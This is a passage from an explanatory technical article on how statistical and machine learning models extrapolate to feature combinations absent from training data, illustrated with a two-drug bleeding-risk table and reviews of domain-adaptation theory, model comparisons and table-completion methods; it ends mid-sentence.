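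An analyst who will not assume a single answer can report a range. With no assumptions, the bleeding risk for patients on both drugs could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so if 4% of future patients take both, the hospital's overall bleeding rate is uncertain by four percentage points. Koo and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how fast the outcome can change with distance from the covered cases. They applied this method to pesticides and high blood pressure in mothers. Methods that assume positivity had suggested protective associations, but these no longer held once the outcome was allowed to vary modestly outside the covered region.

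### How the sample size depends on rarity

For a rare combination, more rows do help, and Aaronson and colleagues give a bound on how many are enough. It assumes that the labels follow some true rule without noise, that this rule belongs to the family the learner searches, and that the learned rule fits every training row. If training and use have the same distribution, a classic theorem says that the number of rows needed to keep the error below ε is roughly proportional to

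VC dimension / ε

The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

When the distributions differ, the bound also depends on a quantity called the weight ratio. For each event that has a probability of at least ε in use, divide its probability in training by its probability in use. The weight ratio ρ(ε) is the smallest result. A rule that is wrong on at least a share ε of cases in use must then be wrong on at least a share ε × ρ(ε) of cases in training, where a large enough sample will probably expose it. The number of rows needed becomes roughly proportional to

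VC dimension / (ε × ρ(ε))

Suppose the training hospital gives both drugs to one patient in 50,000, a new hospital gives them to 5% of patients, and the target error is also 5%. The weight ratio is 0.00002 / 0.05 = 0.0004, so the bound requires at least 2,500 times as many rows as it would without the shift. If the training hospital never prescribes the pair, the ratio is zero and the bound gives no sample size. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that most of the cases that matter in practice are like this.

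The guarantee is also limited to events with a probability of at least ε when the classifier is in use. This matters when errors on a small group are harmful. If 1% of future patients take both drugs, a classifier can be wrong about every one of them and still have an overall error below 5%.

### Impossibility results

A hospital often knows something about its future patients, such as the drugs they take, before it knows their outcomes. Domain adaptation uses labelled data from one setting, often together with unlabelled data like this from a second, to build a classifier for the second setting. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what must be true for domain adaptation to succeed.

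A popular assumption, covariate shift, is that cases with the same features have the same chance of each label in training and in use. For the two drugs, it means that the pair carries the same risk at both hospitals. The paper uses points on a line to show how little this guarantees. The training cases lie at odd multiples of some small step and all have the label 0. The cases in use lie at even multiples, and they could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift, because no point occurs in both settings.

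The learner receives the same data under either truth, so it cannot adapt its classifier to the correct one. Whatever classifier it returns, its errors under the two truths add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem states that for every learner and sample size, there is a truth under which the error is at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%.

The odd and even points lie so close together that a classifier which splits the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two settings. Covariate shift therefore isn't enough for learning to succeed, even when the feature distributions are similar in this sense. Another theorem in the paper shows that it also isn't enough when some rule in the family has a low error in both settings. Earlier work had shown that learning succeeds if the distributions are similar and such a rule exists. A hospital can check the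 similarity from unlabelled records, but whether the rule exists depends partly on outcomes that the hospital hasn't observed.

These worst-case results prove that every learner fails under some possible truth. They are compatible with success in most real cases, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice. But the worst case also arises outside contrived examples. Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the settings are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

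One common remedy is to give more weight to the training rows that most resemble future cases. This remedy has no rows to weight for patients on both drugs. Even when such rows exist, reweighting can increase the error. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with identical training data in which reweighting drives the error towards 0 in one and towards 100% in the other.

### Irrelevant features and the sparsity theorem

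Every new case differs from the training data in some way, and most of the differences don't matter. Aaronson and colleagues turn this observation into a guarantee by considering only sparse rules, which use at most k of the n available features. The number of training rows needed is of order

(d + k log n) / ε

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is again the error one will accept, and d is the VC dimension of the rules one could build on any fixed choice of k features. The term k log n is the cost of not knowing which features to choose, and it grows slowly. With k = 5, it is about 35 for a thousand features and 69 for a million.

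With that many rows and the same noise-free conditions as before, the theorem shows that with high probability every sparse rule that fits the training data has an error of at most ε in a new setting, provided that the features used by that rule or the true rule have the same joint distribution there as in training. There are at most 2k of these features. The others can change in any way, because changing a feature that neither rule uses cannot make the rules disagree.

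Suppose the hospital also records the day of admission, which has no effect on bleeding, and no patient on drug A was admitted on a Sunday. This missing combination is harmless if the learned rule ignores the day. If the rule uses the day, the guarantee no longer covers patients on drug A admitted on a Sunday. The learned rule in the XOR example fails for this reason, since it uses both x₁ and x₂ while the true rule uses only x₁.

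The guarantee excludes the pair A and B for a more basic reason. Bleeding depends on both drugs, and their joint distribution changes as soon as doctors start to prescribe them together. The pair is excluded even if the drugs don't interact, because the theorem depends only on which features a rule uses, not how it combines them. Recovering the answer would require an assumption about the form of the rule. A more general version of the theorem allows some change in the joint distribution and sets the sample size by the weight ratio of the relevant features. It therefore covers rare combinations of these features, but in the worst case it still gives no guarantee for missing ones.

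In practice the condition is hard to verify because the features that the true rule uses are usually unknown, even though one can often list those that a learned rule uses. Noisy labels also complicate the problem, since two patients on the same drugs may have different outcomes. The theorem for that case adds two terms to the error bound. One of them depends on how well a single rule could do in both settings, which one cannot determine from the training data.

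In the paper's experiment with US census data, researchers trained logistic regressions on 81,451 people in California to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of 711 columns each model used. With about 100 columns, average accuracy across the two classes was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% in California but only 77.3% in Texas, so a test in California would not have revealed the drop. The sparsest model, with eight columns, did worse than the 100-column model in both states.

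This association does not test the theorem. The researchers compared the distributions of individual columns, but the theorem's condition concerns their joint distribution. They also don't know which features truly determine income.

### Whether simplicity settles the matter

Choosing the simplest rule consistent with the data does not always determine the answer for a missing combination. Counting features favours "x₁" over "x₁ XOR x₂". It also favours "green" over "grue", which fits the fact that few people expect emeralds to turn blue in 2030. But the two rules for the drug table, "A or B" and "exactly one of A and B", both use two features, so neither is simpler by this measure.

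The tie also depends on how the hospital set up its table. Suppose it had recorded drug A in one column and "takes exactly one of the two drugs" in another. The table would hold the same information, because the two columns together determine whether a patient took B. But the rule "exactly one" would use one column and "A or B" would use two, so a preference for fewer features would select "exactly one". This is Goodman's point about language applied to a table. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features. This removes the dependence on some choices of columns, but not this one, because a column for "exactly one" is not a weighted sum of the original columns.

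With probabilities, the simplest assumption seems to be that the drugs don't interact. But the risk this implies depends on the scale used, and simplicity doesn't determine which scale is right. It also doesn't make any of the resulting figures correct. If 40% of patients on both drugs would bleed, a classifier that predicts a different risk is wrong, however simple it is.

A preference for simple rules can even outweigh evidence. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, a paper on AI alignment, worry that training may produce a simple but unintended solution. They draw on a result about Bayesian learning from large samples. Each candidate solution has an approximate cost of

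n × ℓ + λ × log n

where n is the number of training rows, ℓ is the average loss per row and λ measures complexity. Learning favours the solution with the lower cost. Suppose a complex rule handles a rare combination correctly and a simple rule does not, so that the simple rule's average loss is higher by 0.001. If the complex rule's λ is higher by 10, the simple rule wins until the table has about 117,000 rows. The result concerns Bayesian learning, and neural networks trained by the usual methods may not follow it exactly.

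Two rules that differ only on a missing combination have the same loss on every training row, so training selects the simpler one at any sample size. The simpler rule predicts well if the true relationship is simple in the same way as the model, but badly if the combination is missing because doctors avoid it as dangerous.

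## What common models predict for a missing combination

The drug table provides no evidence for any particular risk in patients on both drugs, so each model's prediction for them depends on how it is built. Common models fitted to the same 10,000 patients predict risks from 4.4% to 9.7% for this combination.

| Model | Calculation | Predicted risk on both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | (100 + 75) / (2,500 + 1,500) | 4.4% |
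| Random forest | average of 4% and 5% | 4.5% |
| Decision tree | rate for B alone | 5% |
| Additive model of risk | 4% + 5% − 2% | 7% |
| Logistic regression without interaction | odds multiplied | 9.7% |
| Boosted one-split trees, run to convergence | approaches logistic regression | 9.7% |

All six models can match the observed rates of 2%, 4% and 5%, but the true rate for the pair could lie outside the range of their predictions. If that rate were 30%, 1,000 patients on both drugs would have about 300 severe bleeds, while the models would predict between 44 and 97.

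### Models that add up separate effects

An additive model of risk has three coefficients and the table has three cells with data, so the model fits the data exactly. It predicts a 7% risk for the two drugs together, which is the risk expected if they don't interact on the risk scale.

Logistic regression adds on the log-odds scale, which amounts to multiplying odds. The odds of a bleed are 2/98 with neither drug, 4/96 with A and 5/95 with B. Drug A therefore multiplies the odds by 2.04 and drug B by 2.58. For a patient on both, the odds are

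0.0204 × 2.04 × 2.58 ≈ 0.107

which corresponds to a risk of 9.7%.

Both models assume the drugs don't interact, but on different scales. Their predictions for two drugs differ by 2.7 percentage points, and the gap can grow quickly when a missing combination involves more features. Suppose five drugs each raise the risk from 2% to 4% when taken alone, and nobody has taken more than one. For a patient on all five, the additive model of risk predicts 12% and logistic regression predicts 42%.

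Boosting builds a model by adding up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the sum so far. LightGBM and XGBoost are widely used boosting programs. If each tree has only one split, it can use only one drug, so the sum consists of one contribution for A and one for B. For a yes/no label, these contributions usually add on the log-odds scale, as in logistic regression, so the prediction for someone taking both drugs approaches 9.7% as training continues. People often stop boosting early to avoid fitting noise. After only a few small steps, the prediction would still be close to its usual starting point, the overall bleeding rate of 2.95%.

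### Models that average recorded outcomes

A decision tree first splits the patients on the feature that best separates those who bled from those who didn't. One standard score for a split multiplies the size of each of the two resulting groups by the squared difference between its bleeding rate and the overall rate, then adds the two results. For the drug table, the score is 0.74 for a split on B and 0.37 for a split on A, so the tree splits on B first.

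Among the patients not on B, the tree can then split on A, which recovers the rates of 2% and 4%. It cannot split on A among the 1,500 patients on B, because none of them took A. That branch therefore predicts 5% for every patient on B, including a new patient who also takes A. The prediction is the same because the branch has no split on A, not because the tree learned that A is harmless to people on B.

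The prediction also depends on how many patients took each drug. If only 500 patients had taken B, with the same 5% rate, the tree would have split on A first. All patients on A would then have shared a branch, and the prediction for patients on both drugs would have been 4%, even though nothing about the drugs had changed.

A random forest grows each tree on a resampled table and considers only a random selection of features at each split. If each tree considers one randomly chosen drug at its first split, about half the trees start with A and predict 4%, and the other half start with B and predict 5%, so the forest predicts about 4.5%. Since every tree returns the average outcome of some group of training patients, adding more trees cannot raise the prediction much above 5%, the rate in the riskiest group. For the same reason, the predictions of trees and forests stay constant beyond the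 training range of a numeric feature. If the last split on age is at 80, a patient of 100 gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical patient of 81.

Boosted trees avoid this limit because they add their outputs instead of averaging them, but deeper trees can reintroduce it. Suppose each tree can split the data twice in a row and always splits on drug B first. Every tree then puts a patient on both drugs in the same group as patients on B alone, so the boosted model predicts 5%. Increasing the permitted depth from one split to two nearly halves the predicted risk without changing the fit to the table.

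A nearest-neighbours model predicts the average outcome of the most similar training rows. If distance is the number of features that differ, a patient on both drugs is one step from patients on A alone or B alone, and two steps from patients on neither. The two closest groups together had 175 bleeds among 4,000 patients, so the model predicts a risk of 4.4%. This is lower than the risk for B alone, which would be correct only if adding drug A made bleeding less likely.

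That figure also depends on how the data are prepared. Many analysts routinely divide each feature by its standard deviation before measuring distance. B is the rarer drug and has the smaller standard deviation, so after rescaling, a difference in B counts for more than a difference in A. Patients on B alone become the nearest group, and the prediction rises to 5%.

### Neural networks

Many neural networks use ReLUs, units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and return it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, meaning that its possible inputs divide into regions and its raw output follows one linear formula within each region. A final step converts the raw output into a probability.

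If the pair lies in the same region as the three occupied cells, the network extends the same formula to it, which on the log-odds scale gives 9.7% again. But the pair may lie in another region. Suppose the network contains a unit that computes a + b − 1, where a and b are again 1 for patients on the corresponding drug and 0 for others. The unit returns 0 for every patient in the table and 1 for a patient on both drugs. Like the interaction coefficient β₃ in logistic regression, the weight on the unit's output has no effect on the fit, so it keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. A weight of 1 would raise the prediction for the pair to 23%, and a weight of −1 would lower it to 3.8%. Two training runs could therefore make identical predictions for everyone in the table but very different ones for the pair.

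In practice, training often favours the additive answer. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, tested networks on a gap of the same shape as the one in the drug table. Their inputs were strings of 15 values, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two. They trained on every string except those in which both of these values were −1. The product fits the training data, and so does the sum of the two values minus 1:

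| First two values | Product (correct) | Sum − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 (missing) | 1 | −3 |

The researchers ran each experiment ten times with a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) and with a random features model, in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the final weights are trained. Both models learned a function very close to the sum. They therefore returned roughly −3 for the missing pair, although the correct output is 1 and no training example had an output below −1.

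Abbe and colleagues prove this preference for a class of random features models. The random first layer represents a product of several inputs only weakly, so reproducing the product takes large final-layer weights. With d inputs, a term that multiplies k of them requires squared weights that sum to at least the order of dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum, which replaces products with simpler terms wherever the training data allow. They call this fit a min-degree interpolator, where the degree is the number of inputs multiplied together.

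Avoiding products can give the wrong answer even when it makes the function simpler. In another example from the paper, three voters each choose 1 or −1, and the correct output is the majority choice. Voters 1 and 2 never both choose −1 in training. When they both choose −1 and voter 3 chooses 1, the majority is −1, but the min-degree interpolator returns 1.

For the drug table, the min-degree answer is 7% on the risk scale, which is the relevant scale because Abbe and colleagues trained with squared error. A classifier trained on log-odds might instead move towards 9.7%, but their experiments don't test this. For ReLU units, their theory gives a weaker version of the min-degree preference, and they report that a network with four hidden layers followed the pattern less closely. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), a follow-up on inputs that are not binary,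 proves a similar result under a restriction called the small features regime. It also gives an example outside that regime where the preference does not hold.

### High confidence far from the training data

A well-known result about ReLU networks concerns a different kind of unfamiliar input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number drives the predicted probability of one class toward 100%. The network has finitely many linear regions, so the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the fastest-growing score pulls away from the others.

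Logistic regression has one linear region and shows the same effect. Suppose the hospital had recorded how many tablets of drug A each patient took, and every patient had taken either none or one. The fitted model would predict a 96% risk of bleeding for ten tablets and more than 99.99% for twenty, whatever the true risk.

A missing combination can be close to the training data in this sense. A patient on both drugs differs from a patient on B alone in one entry, just as a patient on B alone differs from a patient on neither. In a table with fifty features, a patient with a missing pair could match some training row on 49 of them. Hein and colleagues also note that their theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Yes/no features are bounded too. For the drug pair, the likely failure is a wrong but unremarkable probability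 such as 5%, which is harder to notice than one of 99.99%.

Later work has partly revised the account of distant inputs too. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. They measured unfamiliarity by how well a small model could learn to tell the new inputs from the training data. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to move towards the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in training. The researchers traced this to signals that shrink as they pass through the later layers, so that terms that don't depend on the input dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

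In the drug table, the best constant prediction is 2.95%. A network whose predictions moved towards this figure for patients on both drugs would assign them a lower risk than patients on either drug alone. This would be the least cautious prediction so far, although Kang and colleagues describe the constant prediction as maximally cautious. It is unclear whether networks do this for missing combinations, because all eight datasets contained images or text, and two familiar values may produce signals as strong together as they do separately.

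Changing a network's design can also prevent extreme confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class and proves that in ReLU networks this class dominates far from the training data. The guarantee again depends on distance, so it offers little assurance for a patient who differs from past patients in one entry.

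### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a prior guess for every possible patient and an assumption about how strongly the risks of similar patients are correlated. It then updates the guesses using the recorded outcomes. For a patient unlike any in the data, the correlations are weak, so the prediction stays close to the prior guess.

A simplified version shows what this means for the pair. Treat the three observed rates as exact, and use the overall rate of 2.95% as the prior guess m. Let r be the assumed correlation between the risks of two patients who differ in one drug, and r² the correlation if they differ in both. The prediction for both drugs is then

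m + r(p₁₀ − m) + r(p₀₁ − m) − r²(p₀₀ − m)

where p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₀₀ are the rates for A only, B only and neither. The model also reports how uncertain it remains, which works out at 1 − r² times the prior standard deviation.

| Assumed correlation r | Predicted risk on both drugs | Remaining share of the prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 19% |
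| close to 1 | 7.0% | close to 0% |

The model returns the prior guess when the correlation r between patients is 0, and the additive answer when r is close to 1. Its stated uncertainty also depends on r, so it is useful only if r is about right. At r = 0.9, the model reports fairly low uncertainty for a combination with no observations, because the analyst assumed in advance that patients who differ in one drug have similar risks.

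The neutral answer also varies between models. Hein and colleagues prove that a related model, the radial basis function network, assigns nearly equal probability to every class far from its training data. With two classes, bleed and no bleed, it would predict a bleeding risk of about 50% instead of 2.95%. Neither figure is evidence about a patient far from the training data, but a doctor would react to them very differently.

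### Tabular foundation models

Most of a tabular foundation model's training happens before it is given the user's data. The best-known example is TabPFN, a transformer. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), TabPFN's developers trained it on many artificial tables generated from randomly constructed causal models. The user supplies a new table as context, along with a case to predict, and the network returns a probability distribution for the label without changing its weights.

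During pretraining, a program repeatedly generates a table, hides the labels of some rows and adjusts the network to predict them from the rest of the table. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this training makes the network's predictions approximately Bayesian, with the table generator as the prior. For a missing combination, a Bayesian prediction averages the answers of all the mechanisms the generator can use, weighting each by how often the generator uses it and how well it fits the table.

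Suppose, to simplify, that only two kinds of mechanism are compatible with the drug table. In the first, the drugs don't interact on the log-odds scale, and the risk for the pair is 9.7%. In the second, they interact strongly, and the risk is 30%. Both fit the observed cells equally well, so the table doesn't change their relative weights. If 90% of the compatible mechanisms were of the first kind, the prediction would be 11.7%. If the two kinds were equally common, it would be 19.9%. This difference comes entirely from the developers' choice of artificial tables, since the hospital's patients are the same in both cases. Nobody can work out the real TabPFN's prediction by hand like this.

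The prior also includes how the artificial tables supply their test cases. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026), which studies people who change their features to get a better prediction, describes the usual procedure, which draws the context rows and the case to predict independently from the same distribution. A test case can therefore have a combination that is missing from the context by chance, but never one that the process behind the context excludes. If doctors avoid the pair because it is dangerous, this procedure gives the network no examples from which to learn that a missing combination can be a sign of danger.

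### Regions cut out of real tables

The two-drug example shows that models can disagree, but not which default tends to be best on real tables. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It compares LightGBM with a model built from splines, smooth curves made by joining short pieces. The spline model adds together one set of curves for each feature and one set of surfaces for each pair of features, so it can represent pairwise interactions.

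The researchers created gaps in tables with only numeric features and a numeric outcome. In each table, a search program moved a region around the interior of the data, removed the rows inside it, trained a simple model on the rest and tested it on the removed rows. The program kept the regions where the simple model did worst, which produced test regions for 40 datasets. The researchers then measured how much worse LightGBM and the spline model did in these regions than on an ordinary test set.

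The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome of the test rows. It has no lower limit. On the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the spline model's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the datasets, gave a p-value of 0.006, and a t-test gave 0.023.

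The spline model's advantage varied greatly across datasets. Its R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets, but two of them account for more than 60% of the total difference. On one of these, called treasury, LightGBM's R² fell from 0.99 to −0.28, while the spline model's fell only from nearly 1 to 0.90. Without those two datasets, the average advantage is about 0.10. The spline model also did clearly worse on some datasets. On one for correcting temperature forecasts, its R² fell from 0.92 to 0.11, while LightGBM's fell from 0.93 to 0.75.

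The choice of datasets matters even more. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out 18 of the 40 datasets, including 12 on which both models had a negative R² in the removed region. Their supplementary results show that LightGBM lost less on eight of those 12. On two datasets about computer activity, the spline model's R² fell to −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM. Across all 40 datasets, the spline model lost less on 24, close to an even split, but its average loss was much larger because of those two failures.

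This pattern is consistent with how the models extend their predictions. A spline surface can follow a trend across a gap, which helps if the trend continues. It can also bend sharply where no data constrain it, and Dimitriadis and colleagues show fitted surfaces with a lot of structure in areas without data. LightGBM's predictions stay flat across a gap, so they miss trends but are seldom extreme. In safety-critical uses, a smaller typical loss may not make up for an occasional enormous one.

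The way the program chose regions may also have favoured the spline model. For 16 of the 22 datasets, it searched for regions where nearest neighbours did badly. Nearest neighbours and trees both rely on averages of recorded outcomes, so where one does badly, the other may well do badly too. The spline model's average advantage was 0.31 on these 16 datasets and 0.07 on the other six, where the program used a smoother model to choose regions. Six datasets are too few for a firm conclusion.

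This experiment resembles the missing-combination problem more closely than most experiments do. The removed rows come from the same dataset as the rest, so the relation between features and outcome does not change, and individual feature values in a removed region will usually occur elsewhere in the table. But the search selected difficult regions, so the results don't show how models perform on a typical gap. The comparison also left out categorical features and classification tasks, and the drug table involves both.

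### Benchmarks with other kinds of shift

Other tests of tabular models change several things at once. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three datasets from the TableShift benchmark. It measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

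| Dataset | Prediction | Difference between training and use | Training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | repayment of a home-equity credit line | share of each outcome | 2,220 |
| Childhood Lead | high lead level in a child's blood | household poverty level | 11,807 |
| Voting | whether a person votes | southern US states held out | 37,548 |

The reported drops in ROC-AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest on Childhood Lead and the smallest on Voting. Models that did better on ordinary test rows generally also did better after the shift. Loza and colleagues conclude that all nine models got worse, but their results summary also includes some small improvements. The ordinary test set for HELOC had only 278 rows, so a ROC-AUC near 0.72 is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction, even if the two outcomes are equally common. Many of the differences are no larger than this.

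The evaluation included no logistic regression or boosted trees, so we can't tell from it whether foundation models handle shifts better or worse than older methods. Its comparison of pretraining data is also doubtful. It classes TabPFN as pretrained on real tables, whereas *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* describes the pretraining data as purely synthetic. It puts another model, TabFM, in the same group, although its own text describes TabFM as trained on synthetic tables.

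None of the three datasets isolates missing combinations. In HELOC, the share of each outcome changes between training and test data. In Childhood Lead and Voting, the test cases come from households or states outside the training group, so some individual values may be new, and the relation between features and outcome may differ. Any of these changes could cause a drop in accuracy, and a small drop doesn't show that a model handles missing combinations well, because few test cases may contain a missing combination that matters.

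*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies the loss of whole columns. Models are trained on all features, then some features are removed at test time and replaced with their training average, or with their most common value if they are categorical. When 40% of the features were missing, LightGBM's accuracy on the four yes/no tasks fell by about 19% on average. The test is useful for a hospital whose records system stops supplying a field, but it can fail to show how a model treats a missing combination, because filling the gaps can remove that combination from the input. If the column for drug B disappeared, the procedure would enter "no" for everyone. A patient on both drugs would then look like a patient on A alone, and a classifier would predict 4%.

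## When a missing combination can be predicted from its parts

Impossibility results allow for any relation between features and outcome. In many real settings, though, the features work together in a regular way, and a model that assumes the right regularity can predict combinations missing from its training data. Many rules fit the training rows, and the data alone can't narrow them to one, so the model relies on the assumption to do so. The prediction's accuracy therefore depends on how well the assumption holds.

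### Additive and multiplicative tables

Two simple assumptions lie behind the earlier figures of 7% and 10% for the drug pair. Write f(a, b) for the bleeding risk, with a and b coded as before. If each drug adds a fixed amount to the risk, then

f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 4% + 5% − 2% = 7%

If each drug multiplies the risk by a fixed factor instead, then

f(1,1) = f(1,0) × f(0,1) / f(0,0) = 4% × 5% / 2% = 10%

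A table of the second kind has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of a single row. Here the risks with drug A are twice the risks without it, so 5% becomes 10%. Both assumptions are strong because each one fully determines the missing cell's value.

A weaker assumption allows interactions, but only among a few features at a time. Suppose a second hospital does prescribe A and B together and also records kidney disease, but has never treated a patient with all three features. Its bleeding rate is 2% for patients with none of them. The rates for A, B and kidney disease alone are 4%, 5% and 3%. For A with B, A with kidney disease and B with kidney disease, they are 8%, 7% and 9%. If there is no three-way interaction on the risk scale, the risk for a patient with all three is

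(8% + 7% + 9%) − (4% + 5% + 3%) + 2% = 14%

Adding up the separate effects alone would give 8%. The other six points come from the interactions in the three pairs.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, prove a general result of this kind for models in which features act on hidden variables that then produce the data. If interactions on a log-probability scale involve at most two features, the baseline, the single features and the pairs together determine every larger combination. For twenty yes/no features, 211 combinations would determine all 1,048,576. The result doesn't help the first hospital, because its missing combination is a pair.

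### Completing a table from three blocks

Tables with more than two values per feature allow a weaker assumption still. Suppose a hospital gives each drug at a low or a high dose and has tried every combination except the two high doses together. The bleeding rates are:

| | No B | Low B | High B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No A | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Low A | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| High A | 6% | 11% | missing |

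In the two complete columns, the row for high A equals twice the row for low A minus the row for no A (2 × 4 − 2 = 6 and 2 × 8 − 5 = 11). If the same weights hold in the last column, the missing risk is 2 × 12 − 8 = 16%. Adding the separate effects of the high doses would give 12%, and multiplying them would give 24%. The completed table contains an interaction, whose size the hospital estimated from the milder combinations.

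This calculation assumes that the table has low rank. The rank is the smallest number of rows that can be weighted and added to produce all the others. A multiplicative table has rank one and an additive table has rank two at most, so both are special cases of low-rank tables.

In the four-block setting of Simchowitz and colleagues, the corner block of this table holds the four cells without a high dose. The block beside it holds high B with no A or low A, the block below it holds high A with no B or low B, and the fourth block is the missing cell, high A with high B. Each value of each feature has a hidden list of numbers. The prediction for a cell is the sum of the products of matching entries in its two lists, so the rank of the predicted table can't exceed the length of the lists.

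This structure alone isn't enough, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that otherwise one could complete a whole table from a single cell. The corner block must also have the same rank as the whole table. The corner is the only place where both neighbouring blocks connect, so a hidden factor that has no influence there can affect the fourth block without leaving enough evidence elsewhere. The following table, in which low doses do nothing, can't be completed:

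| | No B | Low B | High B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No A | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Low A | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| High A | 4% | 4% | missing |

The corner has rank one because its rows are identical. If the missing risk is 10%, the whole table also has rank one. Any other value gives it rank two, so an analyst who allows rank two can enter 1% or 90% without contradicting the data or the rank assumption. The original two-drug table has the same problem. Its corner is a single cell, which can have rank at most one, so low-rank completion either predicts 10% or makes no prediction.

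Sampling error makes completion harder even when the ranks match. With 400 patients in the cell for the two low doses, an error of one percentage point is ordinary. If the recorded rate there were 9% instead of 8%, the same calculation would predict 8% for the two high doses instead of 16%. At 10%, the corner would have rank one and no weights would work.

Earlier theory for tables with systematic gaps required an exactly low rank, or a sharp drop in importance after the first few hidden factors. In real data, the importance usually declines gradually. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a two-stage training procedure can still recover the fourth block, given enough data, if the importance of the i-th factor falls somewhat faster than 1/i. Their guarantee for ordinary one-stage training requires the importance to fall faster than 1/i⁴, along with a further condition that they can't generally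 ensure. Their error bound multiplies the squared error in the corner by the fourth power of the rank used, which is a factor of 625 at rank five. This is a worst case, but it is a reason to use few hidden factors when completing a table.

### Learning an interaction from one drug at a time

Low-rank completion learns about interactions from combinations that somebody has already tried. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, propose a method called DExtrI for data in which every training row has only one active feature. An example is a laboratory that has tested many doses of each drug but never two drugs together. The model for a numeric outcome Y is

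Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖ · X + hₖ(ε))

The first sum is the additive part, with one function for each feature. In the second sum, each function gₖ applies a nonlinear transformation to a weighted sum of at least two features, which creates an interaction. The random number ε represents everything about a case that the table doesn't record. DExtrI puts this noise inside the interaction functions, whereas most models add it at the end.

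An invented example shows why the position of the noise matters. Suppose blood loss is Y = e^(a + b + ε), where a and b are the doses of the two drugs and ε is standard normal noise. The median patient has ε = 0, and a patient at the 84th percentile of blood loss has ε = 1.

| Drugs taken, one unit of each | Median blood loss | 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| A only | 2.7 | 7.4 |
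| B only | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Both (never observed) | 7.4 | 20.1 |

Drug B moves the median patient from 1.0 to 2.7. Some patients on neither drug are already at 2.7 because of natural variation between patients (they have ε = 1). In the single-drug data, drug A takes such patients to 7.4. If B and ε act through the same function, A should also take the median patient on B to 7.4. Adding the two drugs' separate effects on the median would give only 4.4.

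This reasoning compares the 84th percentile without A to the 84th percentile with A, as if both had the same ε. The comparison is valid only if a higher ε always means a higher outcome, so DExtrI assumes that the interaction part is strictly monotone in ε.

The method represents the functions by neural networks and fits them by minimising

E|Y − T| − ½ E|T − T′|

where T and T′ are two random draws from the model for the same features. The first term is small when the draws are close to the recorded outcome, and the second keeps the model from giving every similar case the same value. Together they make the model match the whole distribution of outcomes. Training on squared error would match only the averages and lose the spread, which is where the information about interactions lies.

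Šola and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, two models that agree on all single-feature data also agree on every combination within the observed ranges. The functions must be analytic, meaning their values on any short interval determine them everywhere, so an effect can't start abruptly at some dose. The interaction functions can't be polynomials, which rules out a plain product of two doses. The outcome must vary continuously with ε, so the theorem doesn't apply to a yes/no label such as a severe bleed. The neural networks used in practice don't enforce all of these conditions.

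Another rule for the blood-loss example shows how much work the assumptions do. Under

Y = e^ε × (eᵃ + eᵇ − 1)

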